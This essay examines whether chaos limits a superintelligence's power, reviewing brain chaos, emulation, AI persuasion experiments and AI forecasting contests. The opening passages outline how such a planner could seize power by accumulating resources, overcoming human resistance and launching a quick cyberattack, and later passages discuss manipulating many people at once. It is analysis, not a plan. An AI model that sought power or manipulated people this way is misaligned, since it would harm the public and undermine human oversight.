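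Money, computing power, knowledge and allies are useful in many possible futures, so a planner can accumulate them without knowing which future will occur. A casino similarly makes money without predicting individual spins of a roulette wheel. On a wheel with one zero, a million £1 bets on red earn it about £27,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only about £1,000. Chaos would disrupt such a plan mainly by changing the statistics, for example through a war or a financial crisis that made past returns a poor guide. Other people's resistance may be a greater obstacle, because a large accumulation of resources is hard to hide.

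A short decisive action, such as a cyberattack that finishes within hours, needs no forecast of next year. The planner may be unable to predict the action's later consequences but still be confident of its intended effect. Someone who drops a vase on a stone floor doesn't know where the pieces will land, but does know that the vase will break. The main difficulty is model error, since the planner may have no record of similar actions to learn from and no chance to correct a mistake.

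### Does chaos in the brain protect people?

Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over people if it could not predict their responses. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. It is less clear whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. According to AI Impacts, recordings of its overall electrical activity are unpredictable, but researchers can tell whether this is chaos or noise only in unusual cases, such as epileptic seizures.

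AI Impacts estimates that the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons is usually less than a second. It infers that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, wherever the brain is chaotic. The horizon formula gives a longer match of up to 14 seconds if the copy's initial error is one millionth of the tolerance, but that is still too short to foresee a whole conversation.

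Matching the activity of every neuron is a very strict test, however. People asked for their name will give the same answer even if their neurons fire slightly differently each time. AI Impacts accepts that much behaviour is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic or may have stable statistics. A manipulator trying to influence many people needs to know only which message usually works, just as an ensemble forecast can give the chance of rain without predicting individual clouds.

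Chaos may be a greater obstacle to whole brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. A simulation must leave out details below some scale, which works only if those details average out or their effects can be represented another way. If chaos amplifies the movements of molecules until they affect behaviour, simulating neurons alone may not be enough. AI Impacts collected estimates of the computing power required, which range from 10¹¹ operations per second to 10⁴³ for simulating the random motion of molecules.

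A brain emulation could still be useful if it behaved like a typical person without matching one individual's future. Two perfect copies of the same person would also diverge once they had slightly different experiences. Random numbers might adequately replace the unpredictable details, unless the brain uses chaos in a way that random numbers cannot reproduce. AI Impacts suspects that chaos is essential to some of what brains do, because it appears in so many parts of the brain and so many species. This is weak evidence, since chaos could also be a harmless side effect of how neurons work.

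### AI persuasion without a model of the brain

Experiments on persuasion are a more direct test of how easily AI can influence people. Barak and Edelman were sceptical about it in 2022, and compared the task to persuading a dog to give up a bone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. AI was more persuasive than every group of people:

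| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

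The AI did this without simulating anyone's brain. Its main advantage was probably the amount of information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

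These results show that at least one kind of persuasion can be done better than human experts do it, whether or not the brain is chaotic. They do not show that AI can control a particular person precisely or for long. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Ordinary forgetting could explain the decline, so it is not evidence of chaos. But the decline suggests that a manipulator would have to keep returning to the same people. The researchers propose testing whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

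### How well does AI forecast human events?

AI systems now forecast political, economic and other events about as well as the best human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and AI. In late August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, which was still under way. An AI system led the 20 August standings with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621.

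A separate contest compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The AI team had trailed by much more a year earlier:

| Period | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
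| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reported a probable tie on the institute's own test, which compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

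### Why a tie does not reveal a ceiling

Two forecasters can tie while both are well below the best possible score. A common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the available information implies a probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

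p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecaster uses the information perfectly. The term (q − p)² comes from the forecaster's own error. Suppose p is 0.9 for every question in a contest, but a professional and an AI both always answer 0.7. Each can expect a score of 0.13, although the best possible is 0.09. The scores alone do not show how much of the 0.13 the forecasters could have avoided.

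People and AI are likely to tie in forecasting accuracy when they read the same news and make similar mistakes. Chess computers drew level with the best human players in the 1990s and then kept improving, so that tie did not mark a ceiling. The ceiling on forecasting accuracy is not fixed either, because new information changes the probability of an event given what is known, and on average brings it closer to 0 or 1. A superintelligence that could gather better data might therefore forecast more accurately than anyone who used today's information perfectly.

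On ForecastBench, forecasters can see the current market price for some questions. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than this price and that none demonstrably beat it. The price may be close to the best possible forecast, or the forecasters and traders may share the same blind spots. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that one company founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If most of that gain came from skill, some market prices are well short of the best possible forecast.

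To find a ceiling on accuracy, researchers would have to give forecasters more data, time and computing power, and see whether their scores stopped improving. They would also have to test each lead time separately, because the ceiling could be much lower for events five years ahead than for events next month. Most of the Metaculus questions resolve within a few months, so they do not test whether greater intelligence helps with the longer-range forecasts that Barak and Edelman had in mind.
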